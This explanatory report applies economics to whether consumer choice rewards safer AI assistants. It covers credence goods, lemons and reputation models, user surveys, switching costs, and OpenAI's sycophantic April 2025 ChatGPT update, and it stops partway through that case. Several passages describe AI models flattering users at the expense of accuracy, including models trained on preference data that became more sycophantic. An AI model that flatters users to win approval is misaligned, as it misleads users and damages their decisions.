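# Does consumer choice reward safer AI products when users cannot observe safety?

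## Why buyers cannot easily judge the safety of an AI product

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs built on large language models. They answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks for their users. Developers compete for these users, usually by offering a free version and charging a monthly subscription for a better one. In most industries, competition helps keep products safe because a firm whose products hurt people loses customers, which gives it a reason to take care even without regulation. Whether the same is true of AI assistants depends a good deal on what users can find out about their safety.

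*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines an AI system as safe if it reliably works as intended. It defines the system's development as responsible if the risk of harm to users and society is at a level most people would tolerate, and if the evidence behind that risk estimate is also acceptable. Ordinary subscribers have almost none of the evidence they would need to estimate this risk.

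The same paper gives three conditions for a market to provide safety by itself. The company must know how safe its product is. Buyers must know too, either before release or from seeing the harm the product does afterwards. And buyers must prefer the safer product and act on that preference, by refusing the dangerous one or paying less for it. For AI, the second condition seems the least likely to be met, and economists have studied the problem of uninformed buyers since about 1970.

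### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974), restating a distinction from a 1970 article, separates "search qualities" from "experience qualities". A buyer can check search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying. A buyer learns about experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product after buying it. A product is called a search good or an experience good according to which kind its important qualities are. Nelson argued that buyers' main control over experience goods is whether they buy the brand again.

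In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Buyers cannot reliably assess the quality of a credence good even after using it, perhaps for years.

The term has since come to be used in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, the buyer can see the result but doesn't know what was needed. For example, a car owner can see that the car runs again after a repair but can't tell whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary. In the second, the buyer knows what they want but can't see whether they got it. The paper's examples are organic food, electricity from low-emission plants, and tuna from boats that use dolphin-friendly methods. A tin of tuna therefore has both an experience quality, its taste,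 and a credence quality, whether it was caught by dolphin-friendly methods, which the buyer can't learn however many tins they eat.

AI safety is mostly a quality that users want but can't observe: they can't tell whether an assistant will mislead or endanger anyone. Asking an assistant for medical or legal advice adds another problem, because users then rely on the same party to identify their problem and solve it. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes this bundling of diagnosis and service, together with the seller's greater expertise, as the root of the trouble Darby and Karni identified. It also cites a finding that the general population in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. This is only a correlation, and doctors may differ from other patients in other ways, but it is about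 what one would expect if sellers treat buyers who can check the work differently from buyers who can't.

### Three kinds of AI safety

An AI assistant has qualities of every type. Its price and interface are search qualities, and its coding ability is an experience quality, at least for a programmer. Safety spans more than one type, so it helps to divide it by who notices the harm and who suffers it.

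Users notice some of an AI assistant's faults. It may invent a court case that the judge can't find, give a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches, or delete a folder it was told to tidy. In each case, the user learns of the error, knows which product caused it, and can switch to another. For faults like these, an assistant is an ordinary experience good, and competition should deal with them reasonably well.

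Users rarely notice other faults, such as those that slowly damage their judgement. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is a likely example. Someone who makes a bad investment after months of warm encouragement from an assistant may never connect the loss with the encouragement, and may well have liked the assistant better for it.

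Behaviour in rare conditions is also hard to notice because a single user seldom encounters it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one assistant fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations and its rival once in a million. A person who has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, would have about a 3.6% chance of meeting at least one dangerous failure in a year with the worse assistant and a 0.4% chance with the better one. More than 96 in 100 users of either assistant would therefore see no dangerous failure that year, even though one fails dangerously ten times as often as the other. With 100 million such users, the worse assistant would fail dangerously 10,000 times a day, so its developer would have a fair chance of discovering the problem by studying its own logs.

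An AI product can also harm people other than its user. A user who asks for a convincing fraudulent letter, or an intimate picture of a classmate, and gets it will think the product worked. Economists call such a harm an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate whether an accused person will reoffend. Bias in it is more likely to hurt the accused than the institution that bought it. They also cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake part. The drivers had a strong reason to want that fault fixed, and fixing it also protected pedestrians. The user who requests a fraudulent letter, however, wants the output that harms someone else.

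Giving buyers better information does very little to prevent harms to other people. Suppose a safeguard against fraud adds $1 a month to the cost of each subscription and saves strangers $5 a month in losses, for a net gain to society of $4. An honest subscriber who knows this but considers only their own interests still prefers the assistant without the safeguard, because they would pay the extra dollar and strangers would get the benefit. A fraudster would pay more for an assistant without it. Safeguards also often make an assistant less useful, since one that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones.

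A fully informed buyer has some private reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but not much. Some shoppers pay more for dolphin-friendly tuna, which protects nobody in their household, although they can't check the label. A disaster large enough to hit the public at large would also hit a company's customers. Askell and colleagues note that a company will not treat such a failure as purely external, though it may still give it too little weight.

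### The lemons problem

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens to a seller who spends money on quality that buyers can't see. Its example is used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a bad one, a "lemon", and the buyer doesn't. The argument also applies to subscriptions, and can be illustrated with a few invented numbers.

In a hypothetical market, half the assistants are safe and half are unsafe. Users would value a safe one at $20 a month and an unsafe one at $8. A safe one costs $16 a month to supply and an unsafe one $5. If users could tell them apart, safe assistants would sell for between $16 and $20 and unsafe ones for between $5 and $8. But they can't, so the most they will pay for any assistant is $14, the average of $20 and $8. At that price, sellers of unsafe assistants make $9 a month on each user, while sellers of safe ones lose $2 and leave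 the market. Users eventually work out that only unsafe assistants remain, and the price falls to $8 or less.

Nobody in the example wanted this outcome. Each safe subscription was worth $4 a month more to its user than it cost to supply, and that gain is now lost.

The result depends on what share of products are safe. If two-thirds were safe, users would pay $16 on average and the safe seller would just break even. At three-quarters, they would pay $17 and the safe seller would earn $1 a month per user, but the unsafe seller, charging the same price, would earn $12. A market of mostly safe products can therefore survive for a while, but each safe seller knows it could earn $11 more a month per user by selling an unsafe product instead.

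Akerlof's own model is harsher, because no cars are sold at all. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that price. The average car on offer is then worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no buyer accepts.

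Akerlof's account of the used-car market fits AI imperfectly, because his sellers know the quality of their cars. If buyers and sellers shared the same uncertain estimate, the market would work again, and cars would sell at a price for average quality. An AI developer is somewhere between these two cases. It may be quite unsure how safe its model is, but it knows how much it spent on testing and what it decided to skip, and users know neither. Price is also a poor measure of the missing reward for safety when many people use the free version, because the effect there would be fewer users or less use instead of a lower subscription price.

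Nelson's work on advertising suggests that a safe seller will do little to convince buyers by announcing that its product is safe. The makers of Pepto-Bismol, a stomach remedy, have every incentive to call it the most soothing one available even if it is the least soothing, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. Similarly, an unsafe AI developer can make the same safety claim as a safe one, at the same cost. A costly signal, meaning an act that a low-quality seller would find too expensive to copy, is more promising.

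Akerlof listed some institutions that develop to counter buyers' uncertainty about quality. Guarantees move the risk from buyer to seller. Licensing, as with doctors and barbers, replaces the buyer's judgement with an outsider's. Economists have since modelled certification for AI and run laboratory markets with hidden quality to see which remedies work. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the same company again. The standard reason for thinking the lemons model too pessimistic about AI is that most AI assistants come from a few large, well-known companies that hope to keep supplying them for decades, whereas used cars come from strangers.

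### Repeat business and reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how well the threat of lost sales can by itself make sellers keep their promises about quality. They assumed away courts and regulators, so that lost sales are the only penalty for breaking a promise. They also made assumptions that strengthen the threat. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer hears of it by the next period, nobody forgets, and the firm never again sells anything whose quality buyers can't check in advance.

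The threat of losing future sales is not enough to keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. The firm then has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat. High quality survives only where the price stays far enough above cost that the firm's continuing profit is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

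This means a price war among AI assistants saves users money but also shrinks developers' profits, so developers have less to lose.

How large does the margin have to be? Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived it. A firm with a good name can cut quality to the legal minimum, collect the high price once more and leave the market, or it can keep quality up and collect a smaller margin for ever. Staying honest pays if

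price ≥ cost of the good product + r × (cost of the good product − cost of the worst permitted product),

where r is the interest rate over the time buyers need to find out. Take the invented subscriptions again, with costs of $16 and $5 and an interest rate of 1% a month. If users discovered a cut in safety within one month, the price would have to be $16.11. An eleven-cent premium keeps the seller honest, which is a remarkably cheap solution to the lemons problem.

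The price needed to keep the seller honest is low here because users discover a cut in safety within a month. Shapiro then relaxed this assumption, noting that some attributes, such as safety features, are difficult to detect even after purchase. If the true quality comes to light only with some probability in each period, r in the formula is divided by that probability. With a 10% chance a month, the subscription has to cost $17.10, which users would still pay. With a 2% chance, it has to cost $21.50, but users value a safe assistant at only $20. Below a chance of roughly 2.75% a month in this example, no price is both high enough to keep the seller honest and low enough for users to accept, so the safe product disappears even though users value it above its cost. Delay also raises the required price, which would be about $20.74 if every cut were certain to come to light, but only after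 three years.

In Shapiro's model, a new firm also has to sell at the price of the worst product until buyers have seen the quality of what it makes. A newcomer with a safe assistant would therefore receive $5 for something that costs it $16 to provide, and the premium it earns later is only the return on that early loss.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) describes the temptation to lower quality as the short-run gain a seller can make before buyers notice. The recurring theme of Shapiro's doctoral thesis, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1980), is that reputation can do a lot to prevent quality from deteriorating but cannot work perfectly.

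For thinking about actual companies a cruder version is handier. Cutting safety does not pay if

s < p × q × V.

Here s is what the developer saves by the cut, p is now the probability that the cut becomes publicly known (not the price), q is the share of future profit the developer then loses, and V is the present value of all its future profit. This reputation condition simplifies the reasoning in both models. It treats exposure as a single event, leaves out fines and lawsuits, and makes the strong assumption that the developer can estimate all four quantities. Klein and Leffler's generous assumptions amount to setting both p and q to 1.

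Suppose that skipping some months of testing saves a developer $100 million and that its future profit is worth $5 billion. If exposure would destroy the whole business, any chance of exposure above 2% is enough to deter the developer, because 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. If exposure would cost 3% of future profit, or $150 million, the chance has to be above about 67%. If it would cost less than 2%, the developer gains by skipping the testing even when exposure is certain.

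Most of the disagreement about market discipline in AI can be restated as a disagreement about p, the chance that a fault becomes known, and q, the chance that users leave once they know about it. Both vary with the type of fault. For faults that users notice unaided, p is high. For slow damage to judgement, or failures in rare conditions, p is low, and a developer may escape even if users would have left had they known. When a product harms other people, p can be close to 1 because victims complain and newspapers report the harm, but q stays small because the paying customers have not suffered. Anything that makes it harder to leave also lowers q. A switching cost is what a user loses by changing provider, such as saved memory, chat history and habits, and a user with a lot to lose may disapprove and stay.

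### Leaving and complaining

So far this report has considered only one thing customers can do, which is to stop buying. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and distinguished it from voice, which means complaining while remaining a customer. He criticized other economists for seeing silent loyalty as the only alternative to leaving. Car buyers worried about dangerous vehicles, for example, could also join together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones.

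*Models of Man and Models of Policy* explains, in a discussion of Hirschman, that exit (customers leaving) may be ambiguous because it doesn't tell the firm what displeased them. Voice (customers complaining) is rich in information. A developer that loses 50,000 subscribers in a month may not know whether they left because of the price, a rival's better model, a scandal or the school holidays. A thousand angry messages about one behaviour are much easier to act on.

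According to the same discussion, exit can even be convenient for a firm, because it is an easy way to be rid of the most demanding customers. With AI safety, the first users to leave are presumably those who care about it most. The developer might then lose a little revenue but receive fewer complaints from the users who remain.

Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving or complaining, but only over faults they have noticed. A user who doesn't know that an assistant has been flattering them has no reason to do either. Third parties harmed by a product know that something happened, but they aren't customers, so they can't leave. They can only complain, through the press, the courts or a legislature, and their complaints affect the developer's revenue only if some paying customers take their side.

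### Why the incentive may be weaker for AI than elsewhere

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, combined these points to argue that market incentives for safety appear to be weaker in AI than in other industries. AI companies with unsafe products still risk losing sales and reputation and facing lawsuits and regulation, as other companies do. The three reached this judgement by reasoning, without measuring how many customers any company had lost, and they wrote three years before ChatGPT gave AI developers a mass market. Their reasons still hold up fairly well, though.

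Buyers have limited information about the safety of AI products. Airline passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and users of a complex machine-learning model have the same problem, made worse by the difficulty of explaining why a neural network produced a given output. If buyers can't tell how risky a system is, they can't adjust what they will pay for it. They could wait and count the accidents after release, but they and everyone else would be exposed to the risk in the meantime. Waiting also works poorly for catastrophic or irreversible failures, because the first accident may be one of them.

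Another problem, which the lemons story leaves out, is that developers themselves have limited information about the safety of their products. They can't test every possible input, and they only partly understand how their models reach decisions. An overconfident developer will under-invest in safety without deciding to cheat. The reputation condition doesn't address this at any value of p or q, because it assumes that a company knows when it is cutting safety and weighs whether to do so. Regulators have the same difficulty, so they may be too strict or too lax.

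The remaining reason in this group is harm to third parties. Besides the court software, the authors mention damage so diffuse that no single company is clearly responsible for it, such as falling trust in what people read online. They also mention harm to future generations, who can't punish anyone, and harm too large for either the company or its insurer to pay for. A company can't lose more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the risk of a worse one gives it no further private reason for caution.

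They give two further reasons: good AI regulation is hard to write, and progress could be very fast. If one company could leap years ahead of the rest, the reward for doing so would have little to do with pleasing customers, and lost sales and lawsuits would come too late to matter.

On their account, competition then makes things worse. In the textbook case, users can see quality and competition raises it. When users can't see safety, companies compete mainly on speed and on what users can see. If coming first brings more than coming second, a company that trims its safety work moves ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to trim theirs. All of them may end up in the same order as before but with riskier products, an outcome they would all have preferred to avoid. In the reputation condition, this pressure raises s, the amount a developer saves by skipping safety work. Skipping three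 months of tests saves the cost of the tests plus the value of releasing three months earlier, and in a close race the head start could easily be the larger sum.

Drug companies also race to be first, yet they don't generally sell untested pills. Askell and colleagues explain that in older industries, regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which has raised the minimum level of safety needed to compete. Shapiro's formula also implies that a higher legal minimum helps, because it narrows the gap between the cost of the good product and the cost of the worst permitted one. If the law forced the cheapest assistant in the example to cost $10 a month to supply instead of $5, the gap would fall from $11 to $6, and the premium needed to keep a safe seller honest would fall in proportion. On this view, reputation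 works best when combined with a minimum standard, and in 2019 the minimum for AI was very low.

The authors themselves raise a second objection, that being first is not always an advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's. If AI turns out that way, a few months of extra testing cost a developer little, s is small, and even a modest chance of exposure may be enough. The authors also concede that treating companies as pure profit-seekers is a worst case they don't believe, because the people who run and staff these companies care what their products do. They warn that describing companies as profit-driven can help to make them so.

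## How people choose and change AI assistants

A developer that makes its product less safe loses customers over it only if they notice and leave. Two surveys, one from late 2025 and one from June 2026, give some idea of what people consider when they choose an AI assistant and how attached they become to it. Neither included direct questions about safety, but both covered related topics such as trust, privacy and the filters that block some requests.

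### How many assistants people use

The later survey, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), covered 1,999 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used at least one AI assistant in the previous month. Zou works for Profound, which sells software for tracking and improving how brands appear in AI assistants' answers. Profound gains if companies believe consumers rely on assistants, but it has no obvious stake in which assistant consumers prefer.

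People who sign up for paid surveys don't perfectly represent AI users, so Zou weighted the answers. Pollsters usually weight a sample to match the census, but AI users are younger and better educated than the country as a whole, so this would give too much weight to groups that are less likely to use AI. Zou instead multiplied the census count for each combination of age and education by an estimate of the share of that group that uses AI, then weighted the sample to match the results. Weighting to the general population would have cut ChatGPT's share as people's main assistant from 58% to 52%. People on Prolific are probably also more at ease with new software than other AI users of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education can't correct for that.

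Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, and counted the one they used for most tasks as their main assistant.

| Assistant | Had heard of it (%) | Used it in the past month (%) | Main assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemini | 95.8 | 77.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude | 79.4 | 34.1 | 7.0 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 78.7 | 35.0 | 4.1 |
| Grok (xAI) | 68.5 | 19.9 | 1.8 |

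These shares were measured at one point in a year when some users boycotted ChatGPT over an agreement with the Pentagon. Gemini reaches almost as many people as ChatGPT, but more than twice as many people rely mainly on ChatGPT as on Gemini.

Using several competing providers at the same time is called multi-homing. About four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Coding is the clearest example of this division by task. Claude was the main coding assistant for 33% of the people who used AI to code, close behind ChatGPT's 39%, although it was the main assistant overall for only 7%. This is roughly what one would expect where users can judge quality for themselves, as programmers can by seeing whether code runs.

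The earlier survey seems to show a much larger share of people using more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of respondents used two or more assistants and 53% used three or more, based on the 170 of 388 respondents who gave complete answers on this point. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit forums about AI and technology and through professional networks. About 80% of respondents used AI daily or almost daily, and half were software developers or students.

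The two surveys disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Awan and colleagues asked which assistants people had actively used in the past six months, and their 82% is close to the four in five people in Zou's survey who had tried a second assistant. Zou's 43% comes from a stricter measure and is probably a better guide to how many people could easily leave an assistant. Someone who already does real work with two assistants can drop one more easily than someone who tried the second only once, out of curiosity, and learned little about it.

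Using several assistants also makes it harder for a developer to notice users leaving. A user who loses faith in ChatGPT's medical advice may start taking medical questions to Claude and keep paying for ChatGPT because it writes good emails. OpenAI would see slightly fewer messages from that user and no cancellation.

### Whom users trust

Zou also had respondents rank providers by trustworthiness, then compared each pair among the people who had ranked both. Claude beat ChatGPT by 59% to 41% among 592 people and Gemini by 66% to 34% among 535. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40% among 1,081. Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, so trust and market share don't always move together. The tallies cover everyone who ranked both providers, including any who had never used one of them, although Zou's summary describes these people as users of both.

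Zou argues that smaller companies have to earn trust through use. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted providers, compared with 76% of its users, a gap of 35 percentage points. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% and 78%, a gap of 24 points. Claude's users therefore trust Claude about as much as ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT, and Claude's gap is larger because it starts from lower trust among non-users. People may also choose an assistant because they already trust it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate this from trust that grows with use.

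If using Claude does raise people's trust in it, that trust rests on experience qualities, which users can judge through use, such as whether it answers well, admits mistakes and keeps a sensible tone. Users extend this trust to behavior they haven't seen, such as how Claude acts in conversations that one user in a thousand has, or what it does for someone planning a fraud. They may be right to, if a company that is careful about small things is also careful about large ones, but they can't check.

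### What users would pay for

Zou estimated the value of three privacy features from choices between hypothetical subscriptions, rather than asking people to name a price. Each respondent made six choices, each time picking one of two plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company used conversations to train its models, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these independently and at random so that the effect of each could be estimated separately. Each choice also came with a task the respondent used AI for, and the tasks varied in sensitivity.

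The next step was to fit a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each plan a score, which is the sum of one number (a coefficient) for each feature the plan has and another for each dollar it costs. If the two plans score A and B, the chance that a person picks the first is

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)),

where exp is the exponential function. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that best match the choices people made. Zou left out the cases where people took neither plan, so the results describe trade-offs among people who would accept some plan.

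Coefficients have no useful unit on their own, but dividing one by the price coefficient converts it to dollars. Suppose the coefficients are −0.04 for each dollar and −0.45 for human review, which are invented but close to those the results imply. If two plans are identical except that reviewers read the conversations on one of them, 61% of people will choose the other. If the plan without reviewers then goes up in price by $11.25, which is 0.45 divided by 0.04, the two plans' scores are equal and people split evenly. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get or avoid a feature, so the average willingness to pay to avoid human review in this example is $11.25.

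Respondents would pay an estimated $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training on their conversations. Users seem to mind a person reading their words far more than a model being trained on them. Between tasks that weren't sensitive and highly sensitive ones, the amount for human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24 and the amount for training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The amount for sponsored answers stayed about the same. Even so, respondents gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more often than any privacy feature.

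The ranking is more believable than the dollar amounts. The plans were hypothetical and nobody paid anything, and only 18% of the same respondents said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Respondents could also take it as fact that no human would review their conversations. Real subscribers can't verify a company's promise of this, which makes freedom from human review a credence quality. The $11.20 is what people say they would pay for it if they could be sure of getting it.

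None of the plans differed in safety, so no respondent had to choose between, for example, a $20 assistant and a $25 one that gives dangerous advice a tenth as often. The privacy figures can't serve as a proxy for what users would pay for safety either, because privacy and safety sometimes conflict. Developers can find rare failures by studying their logs, and if staff read some of those logs, the practice users would pay most to stop makes the product safer.

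There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose between AI assistants that differ in price and safety. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, offered 1,989 Americans hypothetical products for five purposes, from administrative help to romance. Privacy and personalisation changed how much people wanted them. In the registered design of another American experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, the options differ in features such as price, performance, access conditions and type of provider, and only some respondents see a public-sector provider. A good experiment on price and safety would have to describe harm to the subscriber separately from harm to strangers.

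In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models without knowing which was which. Participants ranked and rated the models, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. They preferred the two models that had received extra training on preferences that they and others had expressed in conversations two years earlier. That training had also made the models wordier, more sycophantic, and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests even though the traits may harm them over time. If avoiding flattery is part of safety, users may, at least at first, want to pay less for the safer model. But the experiment doesn't show how much flattery itself affected what people would pay, because the preferred models differed from the others in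 several ways.

### Concern without action

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant was trained on those conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares chatbot developers' policies and reports that most developers train on users' conversations unless they opt out, while others offer no way to opt out.

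Zou counted how many of five privacy measures each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, adjusting what the assistant remembers, using it without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. In a regression that held other characteristics fixed, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more measures than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that users fail to act more because they lack information than because they are indifferent.

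The comparison depends on the units, however. The four points between the bottom and top of the concern scale correspond to 0.67 more measures, about twice the difference that knowledge makes. Knowledge is still the better practical predictor in one sense, because four out of five people are in the top two points of the scale, so concern does little to tell them apart. Knowledge may also follow from action, since a person who opens the settings to delete old chats may discover the training policy there. The whole model explains only 18% of the variation in what people do. Telling people about training would probably lead some of them to act, but this survey doesn't show how many.

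In a smaller survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about tasks they might hand over to an AI agent, such as booking travel or managing money. People who trusted the agent more were more willing to hand tasks over. Worry was again a poor predictor, since concern about privacy had no independent association with willingness once the researchers controlled for other factors.

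Privacy is also easier for users to check than safety. They can find out in a few minutes whether an assistant trains on their conversations by looking at its settings or published policy, but no settings page shows how often the model fails dangerously. If most users don't know whether their assistant trains on their conversations, few are likely to have read safety test results, which are harder to find and much harder to interpret.

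### Safeguards as a nuisance

Complaints are the other way customers can influence a developer. Awan and colleagues asked people an open question about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models and sorted 170 answers by theme. Invented facts came first, with 38 answers (22%). Content filtering came second, with 26 (15%), mostly from people whose assistant had refused a request or blocked creative writing. Forgetting earlier instructions had 17 (10%). Sycophancy came last of the ten most common themes, with five (3%). The researchers did not check whether independent readers would sort the answers the same way, so small differences between themes mean little.

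Few users complain about sycophancy, perhaps because they rarely notice it, although it may also be uncommon or they may not mind it. The difference in what users notice is clearer with content filters. A novelist notices when the assistant refuses to write a murder scene but doesn't see the requests for real poisons that the filter stopped. A developer that simply followed its users' complaints would work on reducing invented facts, which would make the product safer, but would also loosen its filters, which might not.

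Awan and colleagues go further and say the two frustrations trade off directly, so that fewer invented facts mean more refusals. That seems too strong. A model that checks its citations against a database will invent fewer of them without having to refuse more requests to write murder scenes.

The survey also asked people to rate nine possible reasons for adopting an assistant, including answer quality, speed, design and value for money. Safety was not among them. The closest reason was whether the assistant's policy on censorship and content suited the user, which ranked first only among Grok's 26 users. Awan and colleagues think Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. Some customers evidently choose a product because it has fewer safeguards. But Grok's users were no more satisfied than others, with an average rating of 3.50 out of 5, against 3.78 for ChatGPT and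 3.80 for Claude.

### What it costs to leave

A regular user who leaves an AI assistant for good may lose years of chat history and saved memory. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible because anyone can open another assistant in a new browser tab. But they didn't measure these costs, and opening a tab shows only how easy it is to try a rival.

Some of the survey's own results are hard to square with the claim. Respondents were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT and Claude. If the two were interchangeable and switching took no money or effort, a price rise at one should lead most of its paying customers to switch to the other. But only 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose 25%, while 43.5% said they would keep their plan. The rest said they would downgrade or give up AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and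 equal averages can hide people with strong preferences for one product. Habit may also be part of the reason so many would stay. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it after another assistant rated it 2.82.

Zou's respondents rated switching costs among their reasons for choosing their main assistant. The lowest score came from people who mainly use Gemini, and it was still a moderate 2.9, apparently out of 5. In the earlier survey, the second most requested feature was long-term memory across conversations, which will make it harder for users to leave.

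Competitors act as though the barrier to switching assistants is real. In March 2026, Google announced tools for bringing memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini (*Make the switch*, 2026). Sanglaji, a Gemini product manager, acknowledged in the announcement that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Android Authority reported that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memory and history, and that ChatGPT benefits from this because it came first. Google isn't neutral, because it wants ChatGPT's users, but companies usually build tools like these to remove obstacles that people actually face.

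Import tools have made switching easier, although it still takes some effort. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to request an export from ChatGPT or Claude, wait for a download link by email, and upload the file to Gemini. The process may take up to a day. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes that switch as simple for people who know where to look. Suppose switching takes two hours of a user's attention, valued at $20 an hour, and the user then stays with the new assistant for two years. That costs about $1.67 a month, less than the $2.97 that Zou's respondents would pay to avoid training on their conversations. On these hypothetical figures, switching would be worth it for an average user who knew that a rival didn't train on chats. The same user might not switch because of a vague unease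 about an assistant's safety.

Easy transfer can create a new problem for the people who care most about privacy. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that most major chatbots let users download their conversations, that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and that Claude accepts a summary of what the old assistant remembered. But users can't easily choose which conversations to take, so they may transfer conversations about medical worries and family quarrels along with those about recipes. The new company's terms then apply to all of them, including its rules on training.

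The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, released a tool called Selective Memory in 2026 to show that this is avoidable. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own computer and flags conversations with keywords or patterns that suggest sensitive subjects, such as health, money or location. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new assistant. Users currently have to install the programming language Python and go through conversations one at a time, which rules out most of the people the tool could help. The Center presents it as a demonstration to prompt AI companies to build something similar.

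Similar obstacles exist well beyond AI. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault (2026) name poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between the services involved. The Data Transfer Initiative, where Dusseault works, has written a common format for exported AI conversations to address the incompatibility. But in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the organisation still worries that AI companies will go back to using people's data to keep them from leaving.

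Businesses that build their own software on AI models face a different cost when they change provider. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports that a new provider charged about 25 times as much as the old one for a request containing a conversation history of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), because the old provider had already processed the text and gave a large discount for reusing it. The new provider charged 44% less than the old one did for processing the same text from scratch, and it gave its own discount from the second request onwards, so only the first request after the change was expensive. The test covered only one pair of inexpensive models.

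It is unclear whether leaving an AI assistant will become harder or easier. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that it will become harder. People who have told an assistant about their relationships and how they cope with trouble will lose something personal as well as something useful if they leave, and the largest companies will benefit most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects AI agents to do the work of switching, so that a company can hold on to users only through context they can't export or through other people who refuse to switch. Neither work supports its prediction with measurements of user behaviour. Both treat users' ability to take their history with them as decisive. Users can already export transcripts, but a company's own model of a user, trained on years of that user's conversations, is much harder to export.

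## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that praised users so lavishly that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. This looks like customers disciplining a developer over a fault they had noticed only if the withdrawal is taken alone. The version OpenAI went back to also flattered people, though less obviously, and when the company later introduced a model that flattered them less, some customers campaigned to have the old one back.

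Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously, for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI also published two explanations within about a week of the release. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clear a warning the company had.

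### How the update passed its tests

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company and began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. Turley was then overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model.

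Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then randomly assigned these versions to users and compared the users' behaviour, a method called A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

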